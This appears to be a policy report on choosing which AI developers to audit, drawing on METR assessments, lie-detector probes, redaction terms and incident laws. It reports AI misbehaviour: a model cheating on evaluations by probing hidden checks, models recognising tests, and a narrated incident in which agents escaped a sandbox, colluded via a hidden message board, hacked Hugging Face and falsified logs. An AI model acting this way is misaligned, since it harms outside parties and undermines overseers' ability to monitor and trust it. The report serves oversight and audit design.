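In the third audit, the detector scored 0.90 with 3,000 answers and no view of the model's internals, 0.92 with 100 answers and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 answers and one layer. So if a developer won't let testers see inside an internal model, they can recover much of the loss by asking for 30 times as many answers. If the developer does agree, one layer gives nearly all the benefit, and it needn't expose the rest. Mistral's model was an exception, because deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for missing ones.

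The experiment on substituted answers most closely resembles a problem with unreleased models. A tester who connects to "the internal model" has to trust that the answers come from the model staff use, and outsiders have no public version to compare it with. The detector did no better than chance when it had only the final answers, however many there were. Goyal and colleagues substituted inputs, not models, so the result may not carry over exactly. But it suggests that asking more questions won't by itself expose a developer that connects testers to a safer model. To detect that, a tester needs some view of the internals, or records that show which model produced the answers.

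Both sets of classifiers were tiny, with only five input numbers, and nobody knows whether the same trade-offs hold for a frontier model. The lie detector also learned from examples that a benchmark had already labelled as lies, which an auditor would rarely have for a secret model. Its score averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one new kind, in which the model picks a different answer because of a harmful context, detectors trained on the most data scored about 0.5 on two of the models. More data often made this problem slightly worse.

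That is discouraging for anyone hoping to use an existing lie detector on a new internal model. An unreleased model may deceive people in ways that no earlier model did, and a detector that finds no lies could have learned the wrong signs. A selector shouldn't lower a developer's priority because of such a result unless the tester has also tried the detector on kinds of deception absent from its training.

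### When models recognise a test

Even a tester with deep access can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. METR wrote in 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably tell quite easily that it was working on a METR task. METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 records of the model's reasoning from different tests, partly with an automatic monitor that had caught 79 per cent of artificial examples in earlier trials. The monitor flagged seven records, but people who read them found no real case. METR considered deliberate underperformance unlikely but called its evidence weak.

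The problem was clearer in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed what METR called substantial situational awareness. It also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret checks on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

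| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, while a 90-day lead changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.6. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below Mythos Preview on the lowest figure and well above it on the other two. METR treated none of the three as a robust measurement, which a reader who saw only 11.3 in a table would not know. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

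A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over is more dangerous for an auditor than one that cheats, because cheating at least leaves traces. Suppose that 10 per cent of internal models have a serious hidden tendency to misbehave, and that a test exposes it 80 per cent of the time when the model doesn't recognise the test. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has the tendency from 10 to about 2 per cent. But if such a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the test exposes the tendency only 8 per cent of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent, so the selector learns almost nothing from it.

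METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and OpenAI had shared them with METR. OpenAI also avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. METR reasoned that a company that took these steps would probably notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

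This theory can be tested, though a sceptic could object that it takes bad results as evidence that a model is bad and good results as evidence that it is hiding something. The objection has some force, because if a selector treated every clean result as suspicious, testing would be pointless and developers would have no reason to fix anything. But the two explanations for an improvement predict different things. If a developer has corrected the behaviour, it should be able to say what it changed in training, and the model should also behave better where nothing indicates a test. If the model has only learned to recognise tests, its behaviour should improve in tests and stay much the same elsewhere.

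To tell these apart, an auditor has to compare test results with records of ordinary work. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1 of 1,000 test tasks but in 10 of 1,000 comparable tasks for the company's engineers. The tests understate the problem tenfold, so the developer should move up the audit list even if its test scores are excellent. Only the developer has the records of an internal model's work. METR writes that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

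## Assessments inside companies, and who agrees to them

In 2026, four developers let outside assessors test their most capable internal models, and two of them also let assessors work inside the company for weeks. These assessments produced the best outside evidence so far about unreleased systems, but they cover only developers that agreed to take part.

### Examining the company on a schedule

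Anthropic had not released its Models 2, 3 and 4 by early November 2026, although The Indian Express credits them with the recent speed-up in the company's research. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September because its release was close. Someone who chose which developers to audit using only pre-release tests like this one would have learned a good deal about Opus 5.5 but very little about the three unreleased models.

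Auditors can carry out a company-level assessment without waiting for a launch. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from how AI systems, computing hardware and a company's governance interact. A company can weaken its security or change who approves dangerous work at any time, and launch dates don't reliably indicate when.

The visits have to be frequent, though. If assessors make a brief visit every six months, a model that staff use for three months has a 50 per cent chance of being in use when they arrive. They would have to come every three months to be sure of seeing it. Anthropic was finishing a new model every month or two, so assessors on a half-yearly schedule would need to review the records since their last visit as well as test whatever was running that day. Reviewing the records also makes it harder for a company to hide its riskiest uses by suspending them just before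 an expected visit.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check each part of a company according to how fast it changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth, review the company again after a release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. For example, a finding that AI agents can't start a training run without a person's approval should lapse on the day an engineer changes that permission. However, outsiders would not learn of the change unless they had some continuing presence in the company.

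The nearest thing to a scheduled assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Besides the access to internal models described earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read those models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with it which non-public facts could appear in public. It then wrote one report on all four, which the companies had no right to approve. METR concluded that AI agents could not yet have made a rogue deployment hard to stop, but it expected this to change substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, so its conclusion may be out of date before the next assessment.

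### Four levels of assurance

How deep an audit goes matters as well as how often it happens. The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system's properties, largely from what the company supplies | Many of the company's statements, and that it has no undisclosed systems | Every frontier developer, as a baseline |
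| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Fewer statements, but still that there are no undisclosed systems | Developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems and processes, with computing records that could reveal a major undisclosed training run | That the company isn't hiding anything smaller | Early pilots at the leading developers |
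| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, with unannounced inspections and enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Very little that matters | Later pilots at the leading developers |

AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice.

Audits at the recommended levels would not be expensive for an industry of this size. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta received AAL-2 audits at the estimated minimum of $1 million each, and the other five companies in the AI Safety Index received AAL-1 audits at $300,000 to $600,000 each. One round would cost $5.5 million to $7 million. METR alone raised commitments of at least ten times that amount during six months of 2026.

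Companies other than the best-known leaders may also need AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor mostly examines a particular system using information from the developer, so the developer has a lot of influence over which system is examined. This is a serious weakness at a company that may have a powerful model it hasn't mentioned. Company D, which spends billions and sells nothing, has no public score showing that it is close to the state of the art. A selector should consider AAL-2 for a company like that based on its computing power and spending, even though an AAL-2 auditor could still miss a well-hidden system.

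### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what a developer's cooperation can give an assessor. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow the improvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees just over eleven weeks (about 28 person-weeks), ending on October 29. The team had the internal data and interviews described earlier, and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration.

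METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

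The internal models made a real difference to this result. An earlier estimate, in the system card of one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7, according to thezvi. He adds that the scores of the newer internal models rule out the idea that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone. A selector would want to return sooner to a developer that is still accelerating than to one that made a single jump.

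METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggests that the index may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 matters when comparing developers, but the public evidence doesn't settle it.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, a pace that doubled with AI would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

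The Indian Express reports that employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. METR found such estimates hard to interpret. Anyone who ranked developers by them could easily send auditors to the company with the most enthusiastic staff.

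METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, so it had little confidence in this conclusion. The changes suggest that assessors who had left after two weeks might have reported something different.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and indicate which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

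Readers are therefore relying on METR's judgement more than on its data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who complained that the report "is missing too much". METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another competent assessor might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, which is a good reason for a second expert to read the unredacted version. Thezvi thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic to obtain that version.

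The need for Anthropic's consent also limited what METR could examine. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no reason to think Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But a breakdown of computing power by purpose would also help an auditor look for training runs missing from the company's list. In a few other cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

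METR's assessment covered the whole company and drew on extensive non-public information, as AAL-2 requires, but it addressed only one subject. It did not establish, for example, how well Anthropic protects its model weights. A selector should therefore record separately what an assessor checked on each subject.

### The terms of the pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI hosted one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, for three weeks in July and August 2026. They worked on company devices and found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. Their private report was 61 pages long, while the public received a short summary. The agreement also limited what they could disclose about redactions.

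Limits of that kind can mislead readers more than the redactions themselves. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic know that important evidence is missing and can discount the conclusions. But if assessors can't say what a company removed, or how much it mattered, readers can't tell whether a summary leaves out technical details or the most serious finding. Before using such a summary to lower a developer's priority, a selector should ask to see the agreement.

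### Whose models METR has examined

METR's list of model evaluations has 15 entries, 12 of which were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine of these covered OpenAI's models and five covered Anthropic's, including two that covered both. The other three entries evaluated Chinese models that were already public, so METR needed nobody's permission.

This pattern may have explanations other than consent. OpenAI and Anthropic have often had the most capable models, so an assessor that selected purely by expected risk might also have chosen them frequently. But Google had the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' index for a time in autumn 2026, and it has no entry on the list. A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Repeating the 28 person-weeks spent at Anthropic at nine developers would take about 250 person-weeks, or five or six people working for a year. That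 would be a heavy load for METR but not for the whole profession.

The list also understates how much developers cooperate. Google and Meta took part in the company assessments of February and March, and METR has previously run pilots with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. xAI has given METR access and free tokens (units of model use), but METR has published no evaluation in partnership with it. So a developer's absence from the list doesn't prove that it refused. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public.

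Cooperation looks weaker elsewhere. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer appears among METR's partners. The Chinese developers, like Meta, had not signed the EU's code of practice, which requires outside evaluations. METR could test the Chinese models after their release, but those tests provide little information about what the same companies are using now.

The developers covered in a report may not be all those that joined the assessment. In METR's February and March pilot, a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose six companies join such an exercise, three of them have a serious problem, and two of those three leave. The published report would then show a problem at one company in four, although half of those that joined had one. There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but readers could not have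 known if one had.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for the companies to take part together, but it also makes the most extensive set of company-level assessments so far of little use for deciding which of the four to audit first.

### Promises of wider access

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) agreed to independent evaluations. The commitment is voluntary and nonbinding. The table compares the commitment with METR's published work.

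| Developer | Model evaluations in partnership with METR | February–March company assessments | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 0 | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 0 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0 | No | No |
| Alibaba | 0 | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0 | No | No |

The commitment could make the most difference at xAI, the only signatory in the table that had neither a published partnership nor a place in the pilot. A selector could ask xAI which evaluator it has chosen, when the work will start and whether it will include internal models. If the company has no answer after several months, the selector should give its signature very little weight.

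Anthropic has done the most to carry out its promises. In a September essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its staff and systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

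The new terms are better for outsiders than those METR accepted earlier in the year:

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What METR can tell the public about removals |
|---|---|---|
| February–March pilot at four companies | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted them only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, August–October | Any non-public information | That they happened, and whether important findings depended on them |
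| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Information in narrowly defined categories | METR can explain and publicly dispute them |

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, described the research assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators, so the stricter redactions of October may not apply to the embedded team's reports. Selectors can't assume they won't apply until METR has published something that Anthropic would rather keep private.

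Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Even if both sides intend to be fair, the possibility of more access gives SecureBio a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic in its current review.

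### Why standard terms would change the order

On October 14, METR proposed terms that every developer could adopt: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also suggested that assessors examine the same three subjects at each company. The first is internal incidents, including whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second is whether internal agents could cause serious harm undetected. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which METR measured at Anthropic.

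Asking every company about the same subjects would make the answers easier to compare. Standard terms would also reduce the cost of asking, which affects the ranking. In the earlier example, developer A was well documented and had a priority of 1.0, while C was silent and had a priority of 1.44 if its chance of a serious problem was 0.30. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of agreeing to an audit and C has a 0.1 chance. If asking costs nothing, this difference doesn't change their order, because when a developer refuses, the auditor loses the benefit of the audit but also avoids its cost.

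Negotiations do cost something, however. Suppose they take one unit of cost for each company, whether or not it agrees:

- A's priority is (0.9 × 3) ÷ (0.9 × 3 + 1), or 0.73.
- C's priority is (0.1 × 7.2) ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 1), or 0.48.

A now comes first, even though C poses the more urgent problem. If a standard contract reduces the cost of negotiation to 0.1, A's priority is 0.96 and C's is 1.2, so C comes first again. An auditor who negotiates every agreement from scratch has reason to return to companies that have agreed before. Standard terms would weaken that reason, but they would not make C any more likely to agree.

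### What government testers can add

Government institutes also rely largely on developers' consent, including under the voluntary American arrangement. Their agreements can produce evidence that the public lacks, as when the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's Astra models without safeguards. But these agreements don't oblige a developer to reveal a model it plans to keep in-house.

One government agency's access to a model does not guarantee access for the others. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos Preview while CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, did not have it. By then, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Someone choosing developers to audit who hears that "the government" has a model should ask which agency has it and whether that agency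 is testing it or only using it.

Government and private assessors are also more closely connected than they appear. METR works with the UK institute and receives funding from it, and it has a paid contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. These ties may improve government testing, but a selector who wants a second opinion on METR's conclusions should know about them before treating either body as fully independent of METR.

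### Secrets, money and the next invitation

Developers have good reasons to protect some of what assessors see. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, although Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Information that is essential for judging a risk may also be valuable to a competitor. For example, an assessor needs to understand what is speeding up a company's research, but McCandlish argues that publishing this information would worsen the risks that worry METR.

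Brundage and colleagues respond that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted version. This would meet most of the objections to giving an auditor access, but it would not let outside researchers check the auditor's reasoning.

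How much that matters depends on whether auditors have an agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they don't. She writes that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The public can accept a financial auditor's verdict without seeing every invoice because accountants broadly agree on how to reach one. AI assessors are still working out their methods, so other researchers need to see enough evidence to find mistakes. Cotra's argument is convincing for evidence about risk, but it doesn't require companies to publish the details of a training method.

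Keeping the assessors independent is also difficult. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and is funded mainly by donations, which it can't take from employees of frontier AI companies. It does, however, use large amounts of free tokens that the companies provide. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, which excludes, for example, those that own its shares or take its funding. Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer would hire its own auditor. Donations could hardly pay for every audit that such laws require, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. One possibility is a levy on all large developers, with an independent body assigning the auditors.

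An assessor may also depend on a company for a future job. A member of METR's team at Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Such rules would make hiring harder in a profession this small, but assessors have a reason to go easy on a company they hope to join.

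An unpaid assessor still needs the company to invite it back. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and that its need for good relationships influenced the February and March pilot. It offered companies the silent exit partly for this reason, and challenged redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

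Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Mother Jones finds that the arrangement falls far short of bank examiners' standards of independence. Unlike banks, which can't choose or remove their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators to admit. As long as this is so, selectors should give more weight to METR's criticisms of a company than to its silence, because METR has something to lose by criticising and little to lose by omitting a minor fault.

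## Incidents, warnings and insider reports as grounds for an audit

When something goes wrong at a developer, a selector can call for an audit without waiting for the next planned assessment. These for-cause audits are especially useful for unreleased systems, because a model can cause an accident or alarm the people who work with it long before it has customers. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check tied to a product launch would have missed that model.

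### How the breach came to light

The victim, Hugging Face, runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat on the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They later took control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

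The table shows how slowly knowledge of the problem spread.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| July 5 | OpenAI began repairing a service that the agents had overloaded, which later wiped the message board | OpenAI's security staff, who didn't grasp what the board was |
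| July 8 to 13 | Agents rebuilt the board and attacked Hugging Face, which cut them off on July 13 | Hugging Face, by the end |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a breach | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 to 20 | An alarm led OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part | Everyone |

For about eight weeks, only people inside OpenAI could have asked for an audit. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI traced the agents and said so. If a developer with poorer records had been responsible, the same breach might have been mistaken for an ordinary hack.

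The case also weakens the reassurance that METR drew in June from OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol. By then a team at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance. An auditor should therefore test both whether the monitor raises a warning and whether the warning reaches someone with the power to stop the work.

### Three investigators and six days

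On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by three outsiders, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Four weeks later they published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The unreleased model accounted for roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, for the rest. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, but OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check they were trying to fool.

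The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The terms determined much of what outsiders could learn:

| Term of the investigation | What it left out |
|---|---|
| Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were adequate |
| A period from June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI | The signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
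| No ability to query the main model | How it would behave in other situations |
| OpenAI's right to remove non-public information | Some details of how it had trained and used the main model |
| Six days on site | A human reading of most of the evidence |

The original plan was even tighter, with only two days at OpenAI. The investigators first worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them more data, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. Without the return visits, they would have seen less than a quarter of these. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra access, but the investigators could not insist on it.

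Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the evidence was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. If 3 per cent of messages had come from agents missing from the data, the sample would have included at least one such message 95 per cent of the time. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The sample didn't cover the agents' communication by other routes, though there was probably not much of it. An auditor could look for undisclosed models in the same way, by sampling jobs from a company's computing records and checking which listed model ran each one. The method can't find anything that never entered the records.

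The team's reliance on AI is a more serious weakness. Many records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. The copies made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were describing. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and although the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, they weren't confident that they would have spotted them. A second model from a different developer would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to sending it the data.

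This was only part of an audit. The investigators examined what the agents did. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not have permission to confirm its claims. Someone choosing which developers to audit can rely on the findings about the agents, but should still treat OpenAI's repairs as unchecked.

### What a fuller investigation would need

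The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what outsiders should examine after such an incident. Wijk and colleagues say they could not cover three topics on it: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and might correct it. These topics matter most for deciding whether a developer needs another visit. A narrow check of the repair may be enough if the cause was one badly designed test, but if the cause was how the company trains its models, later models may behave the same way in settings unrelated to the test.

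There is some evidence for the second explanation. OpenAI reports that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents, and attempts by agents to probe the systems around them, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this analysis. An investigator would need the training records from May and June to do so, and would also want to interview the staff who ran the training.

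The investigator would also need to query the model. OpenAI told the team that it had shut down and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked two companies. But an investigator who can only read old records can't find out what the model would have done if the target had been a hospital. OpenAI could have kept the model separate from its other work and let investigators run it on isolated machines.

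Repairs can destroy evidence, too. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in July, it wiped the first message board, probably without realising that anyone would want to study it. A developer can't leave a dangerous fault in place until an auditor arrives, so it should copy the affected systems before repairing them. Auditors could require this in their agreements with developers, because it may be too late to negotiate after an incident.

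At a Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour. He also warned that people often can't supervise agents in detail because the agents do too much too quickly, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). An investigator should therefore examine the monitoring system's mistakes as well as the agents' conduct.

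In August, House members asked OpenAI to release some of the missing evidence, the incident logs, and to answer questions by August 24 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late. Casar objected that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was no substitute for public release. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing, and that a legal advocacy group has sued to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

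Congress can compel testimony, and a lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but neither gets experts on site quickly. METR had experts on site within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but had no power to demand anything. A law that gave accredited auditors a right to enter after a serious incident would combine that speed with legal power.

### When the law requires a report or an inspection

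The table shows that existing laws come closer to this in Europe than in California. It also includes the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| Rule | Who can act on it | What has to happen first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer must report, and members of the public can | A "critical safety incident" | A confidential report to the state, normally within 15 days |
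| EU AI Act, Article 90 | A panel of independent experts | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | An alert to the European Commission, which may investigate |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Doubts about compliance that documents can't settle, or signs of systemic risk | An evaluation, with access to the model |
| FRONTIER Act | The US government | Nothing in particular, though an incident could prompt it | An extra assessment, only at the largest developers |

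SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

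The last category excludes behaviour that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Goyal and colleagues write that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the definition is so narrow. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the categories that require death or injury do not apply.

The category on deception is less clear-cut. Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the records. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not its staff, and that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

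OpenAI's defence would probably succeed, which suggests that the law's threshold is too high for a warning system. OpenAI itself describes the breach as a "warning shot" for the world. A better trigger would cover any case in which a model accesses an outside organisation's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Companies could recognise such a case without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Even then, a report under SB 53 would not start an audit, and a private selector would not see it.

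Under the European rules, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so after an alert from the expert panel, even if no one has been hurt and the developer has reported nothing. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. It is unclear whether the panel has issued an alert or the Commission has ordered an evaluation since then.

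The Commission might have trouble evaluating the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so if OpenAI sells that model in Europe, the Commission could open an evaluation of it and ask about the incident. This would not work if the only model involved were an internal one.

### Protection for employees who report a risk

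An employee can report a danger before anyone is harmed. Someone at OpenAI could in principle have reported the agents' unauthorised activity in May, when one team first saw it. Whether staff report such things depends partly on what might happen to them afterwards.

SB 53 has protected whistleblowers at frontier developers since January 2026, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

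These conditions leave unprotected many reports that would be useful to a selector. An engineer who sees something alarming but isn't responsible for safety incidents may have no protection under this law. Even a safety researcher might have struggled in May to show that a few agents leaving each other notes posed a specific and substantial danger. The law also doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell. Other California laws protect employees who report suspected legal violations to the government, but a worrying test result often doesn't involve a violation.

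The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former employees, and the European AI Office accepts anonymous reports. It is doubtful whether these measures would help much if someone works for an American company in San Francisco.

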